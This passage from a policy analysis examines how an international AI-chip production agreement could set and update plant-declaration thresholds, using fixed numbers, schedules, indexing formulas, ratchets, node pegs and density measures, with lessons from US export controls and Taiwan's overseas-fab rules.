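The RTX 4090 is a less clear case of over-capture than people often suggest. By TPP, the card is a third of an H100-equivalent, and it can do useful AI work. But it has no HBM and lacks the fast connections that large clusters need, and TPP measures neither. A separate warning sign for foundries in the October 2023 rule handled the card better, because it applied to products with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The RTX 4090 has about 76 billion transistors but was excluded because it has no HBM.

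That warning sign also left room for evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. It warned that a customer might order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, which would not look suspicious to the foundry, and have another company package it into a product above the limits.

Owners can also keep each plant just below a fixed threshold. If states must declare every plant that makes more than 50,000 H100-equivalents a year, an owner can build two plants that make 45,000 each, and neither has to be declared. American export controls face a similar problem because they treat each building as a separate facility. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore told exporters to treat physically connected buildings as one if any of them makes advanced chips, unless they can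 show that the building they supply does not. This would not be enough for a quantity threshold, because the two plants could be in different cities. The agreement would have to add up the output of all plants under common ownership.

The December rule also contains a model for monitoring plants below a production threshold. An exception allows suppliers to equip certain listed fabs that do not currently make advanced chips. The suppliers must report each installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment to make advanced chips. If they learn that it is, they must tell the government within one business day. Only one company was eligible at first, so there is little evidence of how well the design works. It would suit plants just below the threshold, where a modest change in equipment or output matters most.

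### When a fixed number is the right choice

The explosive yield of nuclear tests made a good fixed limit because it was closely tied to the harm and no ordinary industry was moving towards it. The number of layers in a NAND memory chip makes a poor one because it is only loosely tied to harm and ordinary chipmakers keep raising it. For AI chip production, the best measure for a fixed limit is probably the number of H100-equivalents a plant makes each year. But more and more plants will pass any such limit, so the parties need to know how long their inspectors can keep up with the number of plants above it.

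They can estimate this. If the number of plants above the threshold grows at a steady rate, then:

years until inspectors run out = doubling time × log₂(plants they can inspect ÷ plants above the threshold now)

Suppose the inspectorate can handle 12 plants and the number above the threshold doubles every two years. A threshold that covers 3 plants at the start will last 2 × log₂(12 ÷ 3) = 4 years, while one that covers 10 will last about six months. A fixed number near the top of current technology can therefore work for a few years, but it is also the most likely to miss plants below it. The formula doesn't count those plants, and they could become dangerous well before there are more than 12 above the threshold.

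A fixed number is easiest to defend in a short-term agreement, or in one that the parties must renew every two or three years. It is also easier to defend if the agreement itself slows chip technology, as the MIRI draft would.

The parties should also consider how much someone would give up to stay just under the number. The testing limit made weapons designers give up large yields, as intended, but NVIDIA gave up only part of the A800's connection speed. An owner who holds a plant to 45,000 H100-equivalents under a threshold of 50,000 gives up a tenth of its output and avoids every inspection, which many would consider a good trade.

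If the parties worry much more about missing plants than about inspecting too many, they can set the number low and leave it there. Scher and colleagues take this approach to limits on training, because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A low number requires more declarations from the start, and the parties have to be willing to accept that.

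A fixed number has to be right when the parties sign. The United States could correct its DRAM definition after six weeks because a single agency had the power to change it without prior notice or comment. If every party to an international agreement had needed to ratify the correction, the mistaken figure might have stayed in force for years. Before signing, the parties should test any fixed number against real plants and their products. Such a test would have exposed the error in the roadmap's figures.

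## Writing steps or a formula into the agreement

Parties who expect a threshold to go out of date can decide in advance how it will change. They can write a schedule, such as 50,000 H100-equivalents a year until the end of 2028 and 100,000 from 2029. Or they can write an index, a formula that adjusts the threshold using data such as the computing capacity that fabs get from a wafer. To write a schedule, the parties have to forecast the technology, but they need no data after signing. An index avoids the need for a forecast, but someone must supply figures that all the parties accept.

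Writing steps or a formula into the agreement lets the threshold change without further negotiation. US export control law has tried both, and both turned out to be less automatic than they look.

### The steps in the foundry rule

The American foundry rule of January 2025 includes a schedule for a transistor limit. A foundry or packaging company exporting an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a controlled AI chip, which needs a licence for every destination. "Advanced" means made with a process of 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors.

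The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives exporters several ways to overcome the presumption. A chip designer that the government trusts can attest to the chip's performance, or the company that packages the chip can attest that the finished product has fewer transistors than the limit. The packaging company must either be on an approved list or be the foundry itself, working outside China and other places under a US arms embargo. Officials chose transistor count partly because the foundry and the packaging company can verify it together.

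The limit depends on the date of export and on whether the product contains high-bandwidth memory:

| Date of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

Only products without HBM get the higher limits. This is sensible because phone and laptop processors gain transistors with each generation but don't use HBM. The steps give ordinary products some room to grow, while the limit for anything built like an AI chip stays at 30 billion transistors. A production agreement could do the same, with a rising threshold for most plants and a fixed one for plants whose dies are packaged with HBM.

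The steps are small, though. A rise from 30 to 40 billion transistors over four years is about 7.5 percent a year. If the makers of a processor with 20 billion transistors in 2025 doubled the count by 2029, it would have 40 billion and be over the limit.

The way exporters count transistors makes this more likely. They can multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. A die reaches 30 billion transistors at 200 square millimetres if the process fits 150 million per square millimetre, and at 100 square millimetres if it fits 300 million. The result may be well above the true count, so in borderline cases a company can estimate the number from the design file instead. That estimate still includes passive transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the government to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do no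 computing and only keep the manufacturing process even across the die. When a step is only 5 billion transistors, a dispute about what counts as a transistor could matter as much as the step itself.

### Mistakes in a short schedule

The table has a gap at 2028 because the rule has one. The higher limits apply to exports "completed in 2027" and to those "completed in 2029 or thereafter". On a literal reading, the limit for products without HBM is 35 billion in 2027, 30 billion again in 2028 and 40 billion from 2029. Officials probably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years. The wording "from 1 January 2027 until the next step takes effect" would have avoided the problem.

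The same note contains another error. According to the explanation published with the rule, a foundry must presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count exceeds the limit. The operative text has "below" instead, which reverses the meaning. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the entire entry to correct a mistake in a table of licence requirements, but it did not fix the gap or the reversed wording.

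As with the DRAM definition, such errors would be harder to correct in a treaty, and a state that benefits from one might prefer to keep it. Before signing, someone should calculate the threshold for every year the schedule covers, including years when nothing is supposed to change.

### Dates that moved

As of early December 2026, the schedule's first step was not yet due, so there is no evidence of how well it works. Other dates in American chip rules have not been very stable.

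The foundry rule's deadline for chip designers is one example. Designers based in Taiwan and certain other countries were originally able to count as trusted without applying for approval until 13 April 2026. Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December without changing the transistor limits. Designers needed more time to apply, and the bureau needed more time to process their applications.

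A broader rule followed in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips from such designers. Transistor count therefore probably matters to fewer exporters, and the 35 and 40 billion steps need checking against the amended text before being cited as current law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the rule could change again just as the first step was due.

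The November rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced worldwide licensing for AI chips and controls on the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). That rule took effect on 13 January 2025. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) gives compliance dates of 15 May 2025 for most of the rule and January 2026 for a few remaining provisions. Neither date had any effect because the government had announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the November text, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule "has never been enforced".

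For nearly two years, the published regulations were a poor guide to what companies had to do. The foundry rule had added conditions to one of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions, and that exception disappeared along with the rest. A single party to an international agreement couldn't cancel a schedule this easily, though it could withdraw from the agreement or ignore the schedule. The example is still a good reason to keep a schedule and all its definitions in one instrument, so that they can't lapse separately.

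### The indexing clause of 1979

The U.S. Congress, in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, gave the Commerce Department a power under the heading "Indexing". Section 5(g) was meant to free goods from licensing once they had become obsolete for national security. It worked in three stages:

1. The Secretary of Commerce could issue regulations that raised the controlled performance levels every year.
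2. Goods that fell below the new levels came off the control list.
3. Another department or agency could object to a removal, and the Secretary then decided whether the goods stayed on the list.

Section 5(g) permits the Secretary to write an index but, despite its heading, does not contain one. It leaves the measure, the rate of increase and the formula to the Secretary. The Secretary did not have to provide for increases at all, because under the section the regulations "may, where appropriate" do so.

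Congress later kept the optional yearly increases but also required a yearly review of three sets of performance levels, according to the amended text in *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations*. The first set determined which goods companies could ship under a single licence to approved distributors, the second which exports to China needed only a notification to allied governments, and the third which exports needed no permission. The Secretary had to make "appropriate adjustments" after each review, so these levels could in principle rise or fall.

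However, the amended text made it easier to push the levels up than down. Exporters, industry representatives and technical advisory committees could ask for a revision of the levels for distributors, and the Secretary had to answer within a set time. Exporters and industry would nearly always want higher levels. Agencies worried about security could object to a removal, but they had no similar right to demand a lower level.

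There seems to be little public evidence of how often the Commerce Department used the power to index. The computer thresholds were an obvious candidate, but the government raised them by separate decisions instead of a formula, using the studies and industry forecasts that GAO criticised. Between 2000 and January 2002, the threshold for countries such as Russia and China rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. An index of 40 percent a year would have raised it to only about 55,000. That lower figure was not necessarily wrong, since the evidence for the last increase was weak, but officials and exporters would very likely have tried to change the index.

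We can only infer why the government didn't rely on a formula. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2009) lists high-performance computers among the disputed exports, and agencies may have wanted to settle those disputes themselves rather than by calculation. Coordinating with allies was probably another obstacle. The 1979 Act required a yearly review of controls that the United States maintained alone, but allowed three years between reviews of controls it maintained with other countries. If working with allies made a list harder to keep current, an agreement between rivals will be at least as hard to update.

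### A worked index

Consider a plant that makes 40,000 H100-equivalents a year. It never adds a wafer, but better chip designs raise its output per wafer by 40 percent a year. The agreement requires states to declare plants that make more than 100,000. With a fixed threshold, the plant crosses the line after:

log(100,000 ÷ 40,000) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 2.7 years

Now suppose the parties index the threshold to output per wafer. If their measure is accurate, the threshold also rises by 40 percent a year and the plant never reaches it. If the measure picks up only 30 percent growth, the threshold falls behind:

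| Year | Plant's output | Fixed threshold | Indexed at 30% | Indexed at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 56,000 | 100,000 | 130,000 | 140,000 |
| 2 | 78,400 | 100,000 | 169,000 | 196,000 |
| 3 | 109,800 | 100,000 | 219,700 | 274,400 |
| 4 | 153,700 | 100,000 | 285,600 | 384,200 |
| 5 | 215,100 | 100,000 | 371,300 | 537,800 |

After five years, the threshold indexed at 30 percent stands at 371,300 ÷ 537,800, or about 69 percent of where accurate indexing would have put it. In general, the ratio after n years is:

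((1 + measured growth) ÷ (1 + actual growth))ⁿ

An error of ten percentage points compounds over time. The measure could also overstate growth. If it showed 50 percent growth, the threshold would be 41 percent too high after five years. The threshold indexed at 30 percent still delays the plant's declaration by nearly a decade, since the plant doesn't cross it until about year 12.

An index that accurately tracks output per wafer is equivalent to a fixed limit on wafers. If a wafer yields 50 H100-equivalents at the start, a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents is the output of 2,000 wafers. A threshold that rises exactly as fast as output per wafer always equals 2,000 wafers. The parties could therefore write "2,000 wafers of AI chips a year" instead of a formula.

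The main objection to indexing is that parties worried about the total amount of computing power would lose information they wanted. The plant in the example produces about 438,000 H100-equivalents in its first five years, and with accurate indexing its state never has to declare any of them.

An index can even exempt a plant that hasn't changed. Suppose a second plant makes 120,000 H100-equivalents a year with an old design and never improves. It is above the threshold in year 0, but the accurate index raises the threshold above the plant's output within a year. The best reason for full indexing is that it keeps the number of declared plants manageable, so the parties should index only as much as the inspectors' workload requires.

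### Data and delay

The measure in the formula should be hard to manipulate and close to what the parties care about, but these aims conflict. TPP per chip is easy to check but is a poorer guide to a plant's capacity than output per wafer. Output per wafer is harder to check because it depends on how many working dies a plant gets from each wafer, which manufacturers keep secret. If plant owners supply the figures, those just above the threshold will benefit from reporting high growth, because this raises the threshold for everyone.

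Foundries are probably the best place to collect data, because there are so few of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this argument when it required foundries to report certain AI chips they made for authorised designers. The reports covered the designer, product names and quantity sold, and were due about a month after the end of each quarter. If foundries sent similar reports to an inspectorate, with wafer counts added, the inspectorate could calculate an average output per wafer. It could publish this average without revealing any one firm's figures, provided that the average covered enough firms.

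The agreement also needs a substitute in case the measure disappears or its publisher changes the method. An outside publication can also be a poor basis for a formula. The industry roadmap behind the American DRAM definition described a theoretical chip, and a formula based on it would have repeated the error every year.

Data are always somewhat old. If output per wafer grows by 40 percent a year, the threshold will be at 71 percent of its intended level when the figures are a year old, and at 60 percent when they are eighteen months old. Unlike an error in the growth rate, this gap doesn't widen as long as growth is steady, so the parties can correct for it by choosing a higher starting number. Parties that mainly fear missing plants may prefer to leave the threshold low.

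Some delay is useful because owners need notice before a new threshold applies. Chip performance also tends to jump when a new design arrives. Averaging it over two or three years keeps the threshold from jumping too, but adds more delay.

The wording of the formula matters as well. It should calculate the threshold from the starting year every time:

threshold = 100,000 × (output per wafer now ÷ output per wafer in the starting year)

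The alternative is to multiply last year's threshold by last year's growth, which carries any mistake into every later threshold. Suppose output per wafer rises from 50 to 70 H100-equivalents in the first year, but someone reports 90. Both formulas give a threshold of 180,000 instead of 140,000. The next year, output rises to 98 and is reported correctly. The formula above gives 196,000, which is right. The alternative adds the 40 percent growth from 70 to 98 to the mistaken 180,000 and gives 252,000, which is 29 percent too high. The error will remain until someone amends the threshold.

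### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling is the highest value that the formula can produce without a new decision by the parties. In the example, if the threshold rises 30 percent a year but may not exceed 200,000, it reaches the ceiling after about 2.6 years. The plant then crosses the threshold after about 4.8 years, instead of 12 without the ceiling. A ceiling lets the parties index for a few years, while they are fairly confident of the consequences, after which they have to review the number.

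A floor matters most when the formula can lower the threshold, which the parties might want in order to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate cited by Scher and colleagues, an index that followed algorithms alone would lower the threshold from 100,000 to about 400 in five years, which is too low for any inspectorate to enforce.

The lower and upper bounds from the parties' reviews are natural values for the floor and ceiling, though the parties would have to recalculate them from time to time. If the lower bound rises above the upper bound, no formula can produce a threshold that satisfies both.

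Very small production runs may need a separate minimum threshold. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for an exemption from the foundry rule for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and was willing to limit it to chips without HBM or an equivalent. It also wanted to exempt shared wafers on which several customers make prototypes, typically a few hundred dies per design. If officials insisted on a limit, it proposed 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. The association represents the companies that have to comply with the rule, but its request is reasonable because prototype wafers add almost nothing to the world's computing power and could generate a lot of declarations. An agreement would still need to add up each customer's runs over a year, because customers could otherwise use the exemption to order AI chips in small batches.

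### One-way ratchets

The 1979 version of section 5(g) provided for increases in performance levels but not for reductions. A similar rule in a production agreement would let the threshold rise but never fall. Owners would like this, because a plant that no longer had to be declared would stay exempt unless it grew.

If an error sets the threshold too high, an upward ratchet locks in the resulting under-capture. For example, the mistaken report raised the threshold to 180,000 when it should have been 140,000. If output per wafer keeps growing by 40 percent a year, the correct threshold passes 180,000 within nine months, and the error does little harm. If growth slows to 5 percent, this takes about five years. If growth stops, the threshold stays too high permanently.

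An upward ratchet also prevents downward corrections made for reasons other than bad data. The Bureau of Industry and Security used 30 billion transistors in the foundry rule because its earlier warning sign, set at 50 billion, had missed some powerful chips. A strict upward ratchet would have prevented the change to a lower number.

A downward ratchet lets the parties lower the threshold when algorithms improve or a new design makes older plants relevant, but they can't raise it again when ordinary products reach it. Firms will complain about the resulting over-capture, but the parties won't be able to correct it. The ratchet may also make the parties reluctant to lower the threshold at all, since a state that doubts a reduction will be more willing to try it if it can be reversed.

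Section 5(g) limited its ratchet by letting agencies object to the removal of particular goods. An agreement could likewise let a state object when a higher threshold would exempt a particular plant from declaration. That plant would still have to be declared, while the threshold rose for all the others. This would cover the occasional plant that is more dangerous than its output suggests. But the Secretary of Commerce settled objections under the American system, and an agreement would have to name someone to do the same. Otherwise, every objection would either be a veto or have no effect.

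A formula that can both lower and raise the threshold, but raises it more slowly, is probably better than either ratchet. The threshold could fall as soon as one yearly calculation supports it, but rise only when two in a row do, so a single bad report could never exempt a plant. In the example, the false figure of 90 would have no effect in the first year, and by the second the inspectorate would have the correct figure of 98. However, increases would take a year longer, and during that year states would have to declare some plants that they could otherwise have left out.

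## Tying the threshold to the most advanced process in production

A pegged threshold depends only on the leading node. An agreement might require states to declare every plant "within two generations of the leading node". TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025, so that rule would now cover plants at 2, 3 and 5 nm. A plant whose best process is 7 nm would be exempt because it is three generations behind.

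Tying the threshold to the most advanced process in production keeps it current without anyone having to make forecasts or collect secret factory data. As makers of ordinary chips move to newer processes, the threshold moves too. Chipmakers publish their plans years ahead, so an owner can estimate when an older plant will no longer be covered. Few companies can run the newest processes, which should keep the number of declared plants manageable.

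The number of plants that states must declare can still grow, because a peg fixes only how many generations they must declare, and the number of plants in each generation depends on demand for chips. The Tribune's *Taiwan clears USD 44 billion in TSMC investments for United States expansion* reports that TSMC runs 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and is working on 13 more. Its plans for Arizona have grown from three fabs to ten.

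### The two-generation gap in American practice

In March 2001 a senior Commerce Department official told GAO that the United States used export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. This practice did not appear in any regulation. When GAO described it in April 2002, the Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that it was policy. But Commerce wrote in its comments that officials limited certain exports to technology two generations behind the state of the art.

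GAO counted each cut of about 28 percent in feature size, the size of a circuit's components, as one generation. The gap is then:

generations behind = log(Chinese feature size ÷ US feature size) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.72)

In 1986, Chinese plants made chips at 5 microns and American plants at 1 micron (a micron is 1,000 nm), a gap of 4.9 generations. GAO estimated that in 2002 Chinese plants were at 0.18 microns and American plants at 0.13, a gap of one generation. China's lag had shrunk from between seven and ten years to two years or less. A GAO follow-up in 2008 found China still one generation behind.

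The controls missed their target, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with pegs. Other countries sold China what American firms could not. For example, in May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore sell a machine to a Chinese research institute, which then bought a similar one from the German firm Aixtron. A declaration rule doesn't depend on stopping sales, so we can learn little from this failure about how such a rule would work.

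Sources disagreed about the state of the art in 2001. An expert at the Naval Research Laboratory told GAO it was 0.18 micron, while industry put it at 0.13, a full generation ahead. It was also hard to say how advanced a plant was, because engineers could tune some Chinese equipment designed for the 0.25–0.18 micron range to make chips in the 0.18–0.13 range. A plant just outside the threshold might therefore cross it without buying new machines, so a declaration should cover what a plant could make as well as what it makes now.

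The peg was also unwritten, so firms could not tell which standard officials would apply to a licence. The published control list still used a fixed level of 0.50 micron, about four generations behind the leading process.

A country well behind the leading node can still have chips good enough for a first-rate weapon, which counts against any measure of how far behind a country is. In another example from GAO's report, the avionics of the F-22, then America's newest fighter, ran on a processor with 0.8 micron features, when China could already make chips at least four generations more advanced.

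### Sullivan's case against the sliding scale

In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the idea of a fixed gap. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He argued that the strategic environment had changed and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The October 2022 controls, which set fixed levels, followed three weeks later.

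Sullivan's reason was that these chips are foundational and speed up progress in many other fields. He gave no evidence that the two-generation gap had caused any particular harm, but he was right about the weakness of a sliding scale, which allows the rival to advance each time the United States does.

Sullivan's objection to relative measures still applies to a declaration agreement, even though the parties aren't trying to preserve a lead and the part of his argument about winning a race is therefore irrelevant. That objection matches the best argument for a fixed number.

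### Taiwan's rule for overseas fabs

Taiwan used a peg to keep its chipmakers' best processes at home. Taipei Times reported in November 2024 that Taiwanese firms could make chips abroad only if the process was at least one generation behind their domestic fabs. The government lifted that restriction in early 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions*, and the economics minister said private businesses should make their own decisions.

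In April the legislature tightened the law again. The amended Article 22 of the Act for Industrial Innovation requires companies to get approval for overseas investments that exceed a designated threshold or could harm national security or economic development (Taipei Times, 2025). Article 22 is worded generally, and heise online's *Now official* traces the chip rule to the premier, who said the government wanted "N minus 1", where N is the leading process.

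By December, Taiwan's rule was N minus 2. A deputy minister of the National Science and Technology Council told legislators that firms could export only technology two generations behind the state of the art, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS News. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* described the rule as still under consideration. This is the latest version that specifies a number, which appears to be set by government policy rather than by statute. The economics ministry's priorities, as The Tribune reported them in September 2026, include keeping the most advanced technologies in Taiwan but set no number of generations.

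The stated gap went from one generation to none, back to one and then to two in about thirteen months. A single government can change the gap this quickly, but the parties to an agreement would find it much harder. Although that is good for stability, it means that they need to choose the right gap at the start.

An agreement should also state which date officials use to count generations. Tseng and Shih (2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*) report that in March 2026 the ministry let TSMC use its 3 nm process at a plant due to open in 2028. At approval, 3 nm was one generation behind. By 2028 it should be at least two behind, because TSMC expects to have its A14 process in production by then. The approval fits N minus 2 only if officials count generations as of the plant's opening.

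### Pegging to the country that is behind

In July 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to use Chinese rather than American capability as the benchmark for chip exports. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) quotes his call for a "floating technical benchmark" set slightly above what China could make itself.

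He gave the details in an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), under the name "rolling technical threshold". It would work like this:

1. American intelligence agencies assess every year which chips China can make at a commercially relevant scale, and how many.
2. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets export limits from that assessment, using total processing performance, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth.
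3. American firms may sell China chips that are at most marginally better than its own best.
4. A separate limit keeps China's total AI computing capacity, including chips it makes itself, to 10 percent of America's.

The letter does not define "marginally". The limit on the total is meant to stop a buyer from building up a large capacity from chips that each fall below the threshold. This was a letter to the Commerce Secretary rather than a bill, and it concerned exports of finished chips, not the declaration of plants. After President Trump decided in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell its H200 to China, Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary again to ask for an explanation, as Nellis reported for Reuters.

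The proposal is still useful to a drafter because a threshold pegged to the world's leading node could exempt a country that is behind. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from a Washington think tank, quotes an observer who judged Chinese firms to be two generations behind, the same as five years earlier. If that is right, a threshold set two generations behind the leading node would fall at the level of China's best plants. Whether China declares those plants or nothing would then depend on a dispute over a single generation. An agreement in which only one side declares its fabs would probably not last.

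The parties could instead tie the threshold to each state's own best process. If every state had to declare its plants within one generation of its best process, each party with chip plants would have something to declare. A state would also gain little by understating its best process, because that would lower its threshold and bring in more of its older plants. But a state with only old technology would have to declare plants that don't matter, and the threshold would differ from country to country. The yearly assessment would also need a new source, since China is unlikely to accept figures from American intelligence.

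### When 5 nm plants drop out

The main difficulty with tying the threshold to the most advanced process in production is that, as that process advances, the threshold stops covering plants that can still make dangerous chips. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in late 2025. Its next processes are A16, which in 2024 it planned to start in the second half of 2026, and A14, due by 2028. The names refer to 16 and 14 angstroms, or 1.6 and 1.4 nm. In late September 2026, according to The Tribune, 2 nm was still the most advanced process in volume production.

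Under a two-generation peg, a plant becomes exempt when a third newer generation starts production. The date depends on whether A16 counts as a generation:

| Plant's best process | Exempt from, if A16 counts | Exempt from, if A16 does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Start of 2 nm (late 2025) | Start of 2 nm (late 2025) |
| 5 nm | Start of A16 (planned for late 2026) | Start of A14 (planned for 2028) |
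| 3 nm | Start of A14 (planned for 2028) | First generation after A14 |
| 2 nm | First generation after A14 | Second generation after A14 |

TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5 nm process. A 5 nm plant that became exempt could still make as many H100s as before, and might make more, because phone makers would be moving their orders to newer processes and freeing capacity. In the earlier five-plant example, the 5 nm plant made 7.5 million H100-equivalents a year, 150 times the output that the parties considered worrying.

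A threshold set two generations behind the most advanced process would have exempted 7 nm plants around November 2025, even though NVIDIA's A100 is a 7 nm chip. Trend's *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus*, an Austrian report from November 2026, puts most leading AI chips at 7 nm or below.

### Is A16 a generation?

A16 seems to count as a new generation under Taiwan's old one-generation rule. Data Center Dynamics explained that TSMC could not make 2 nm chips abroad until A16 entered volume production at home, which makes sense only if A16 is one generation ahead of 2 nm. TrendForce relayed a similar count, describing 3 nm production in 2027 as at least two generations behind. If A16 doesn't count, 3 nm will be only one generation behind until A14 arrives.

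GAO's old definition gives the opposite answer. Going by the names, moving from 2 nm to A16 is a cut of 20 percent, well short of 28 percent, while moving from 2 nm to A14 is a cut of 30 percent. TSMC's product plans also make A16 look like a branch of the 2 nm generation. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reports that TSMC expects to have two flagship processes side by side from late 2026: an improved 2 nm process for consumer devices, and A16 for power-hungry data-centre chips. Only A16 delivers power from the back of the wafer.

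The answer could move the release of 5 nm plants by about two years. The parties could settle the question by listing the processes and their generations in an annex, but the list would soon need new entries. TSMC's roadmap already includes an A13 and an A12 (Shilov 2026, *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*).

The length of a generation also varies. In 2002, GAO equated two generations with three to four years. TSMC took more than four years to get from 7 nm to 3 nm, and more than five to get from 5 nm to 2 nm. A threshold defined in generations would therefore keep a plant under declaration for longer now than it would have in 2002. If progress sped up again, plants would drop out sooner.

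### Who decides which node leads

Companies announce their own nodes, and their announcements don't all mean the same thing. Samsung announced production at 3 nm in June 2022, half a year before TSMC. Parties to an agreement that relied on announcements would have had to decide whether Samsung's small initial output counted. The agreement therefore needs to define "volume production", for example as a minimum number of wafers a month sold to outside customers in two consecutive quarters.

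Whoever certifies the node should not have to rely on the manufacturer alone. A company that owns many 5 nm plants gains if a newer process is certified as the most advanced too early, because its older plants then fall outside the threshold. A good independent check is for a laboratory to buy a finished phone or server, cut open the chip and measure it. This confirms that the process exists and that products made with it are on sale, but it can't show how many wafers the fab made.

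Process names are a poor guide to generations. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7". TSMC sells a 4 nm process that belongs to its 5 nm family. If the parties had counted 4 nm as a generation of its own, a two-generation peg would have released 7 nm plants in 2022 instead of 2025.

Process names also exaggerate progress. If 3 nm and 2 nm were real lengths, the newer process would fit (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25 times as many transistors into the same area, but TSMC advertises about 1.15 times as many.

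### Density as a substitute

The parties could drop the names and peg the threshold to transistor density. GAO's generation, a 28 percent cut in length, corresponds to a density increase of 1 ÷ 0.72², or about 1.9 times. Two such generations make about 3.7 times, so a state would declare a plant if:

plant's best density ≥ leading density ÷ 3.7

TSMC has advertised density gains of about 1.8 times from 7 to 5 nm, 1.6 times from 5 to 3 nm and 1.15 times from 3 to 2 nm. For the next processes it promises up to 1.1 times for A16 and about 1.2 times for A14, both compared with 2 nm. Multiplying these together gives a rough scale on which 7 nm is 1 and 5 nm is 1.8:

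| Leading process | Its density | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| 2 nm | 3.3 | 0.89 |
| A16 | 3.6 | 0.98 |
| A14 | 4.0 | 1.07 |

On these figures, 7 nm plants stay above the threshold until A14 arrives. Plants at 5 nm stay above it until the leading density reaches about 6.7, which will take about three generations after A14 if each raises density by 20 percent. How A16 is classified also matters much less, because it moves the threshold by a tenth at most.

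The scale is only approximate, because TSMC's figures are for different mixes of circuits and the memory cells on a logic die shrink much less than the rest. The agreement would need a standard test. In 2017 Mark Bohr, a senior engineer at Intel, proposed one that uses two common building blocks of logic chips, a NAND gate and a scan flip-flop:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop ÷ its area)

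Intel had an interest in comparing processes by transistor density, since its 10 nm process looked better by density than by name. But density is a physical property that a laboratory can check on a finished chip.

Density will probably become less informative. Liao (2026) argues in *Chip competition is getting fierce* that beyond 2 nm companies compete on transistor design, backside power and packaging as well as on smaller dimensions. A process could then become much better for AI with little change in density. A density peg is also still relative, so it would eventually release 5 nm plants, though later than a peg to node names would.

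### A peg with an absolute floor

The usual response to this problem is to add an absolute floor, a level of technology at which states must always declare a plant. For indexed thresholds, this is called a ceiling because it stops the threshold from rising further. With a floor of 7 nm, a state would have to declare any plant that is within two generations of the leading node or can make chips at 7 nm or better.

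Companies and governments already use absolute levels to restrict access to AI chips. After new American rules took effect in November 2026, TSMC restricted some Chinese designers to older technology, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Trend gives 28 and 40 nm as examples, both far less advanced than the 7 nm at which most leading AI chips begin. The 16/14 nm level in the 2022 controls lies in between, and would suit parties who expect better designs to make older processes useful.

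But a floor can make the peg redundant. A peg set two generations behind the leading node now stands at 5 nm. A floor of 7 nm already covers more plants, and the gap will widen as the leading node advances. An agreement signed today with those two numbers would in effect have a fixed threshold of 7 nm.

The peg matters only if it starts at a much older process than the floor. Counting TSMC's processes back from 2 nm gives 3, 5, 7, 10 and 16 nm, so a peg of five generations would start at 16 nm. If A16 doesn't count as a generation, the threshold would move to 10 nm when A14 enters production around 2028, and to 7 nm one generation later, perhaps in 2031, where the floor would stop it. This works much like a two-step schedule, except that the dates depend on when the technology arrives. It would release older plants gradually as ordinary production spreads, and a mistake about what counts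 as a generation would shift a step by a few years but never exempt a 7 nm plant.

After the last step, the parties have a fixed threshold again, with the same growing over-capture. They may also have set the floor too high. If designers learned to make good AI chips in 14 nm plants, the parties would need to lower the threshold, but the peg would not show this. Someone would have to study those plants and have the authority to propose a change.

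## Giving a technical body power to change the number

If engineers learn to make good AI chips in 14 nm plants, someone has to find out, work out what it means for the threshold and get the number changed. The parties can give this job to a technical body. They then have to decide who sits on it, what data it gets, whether it advises or decides, who can block it and when a change takes effect. The power to block is especially important, because even excellent experts are of little use if one government can quietly stall their proposals.

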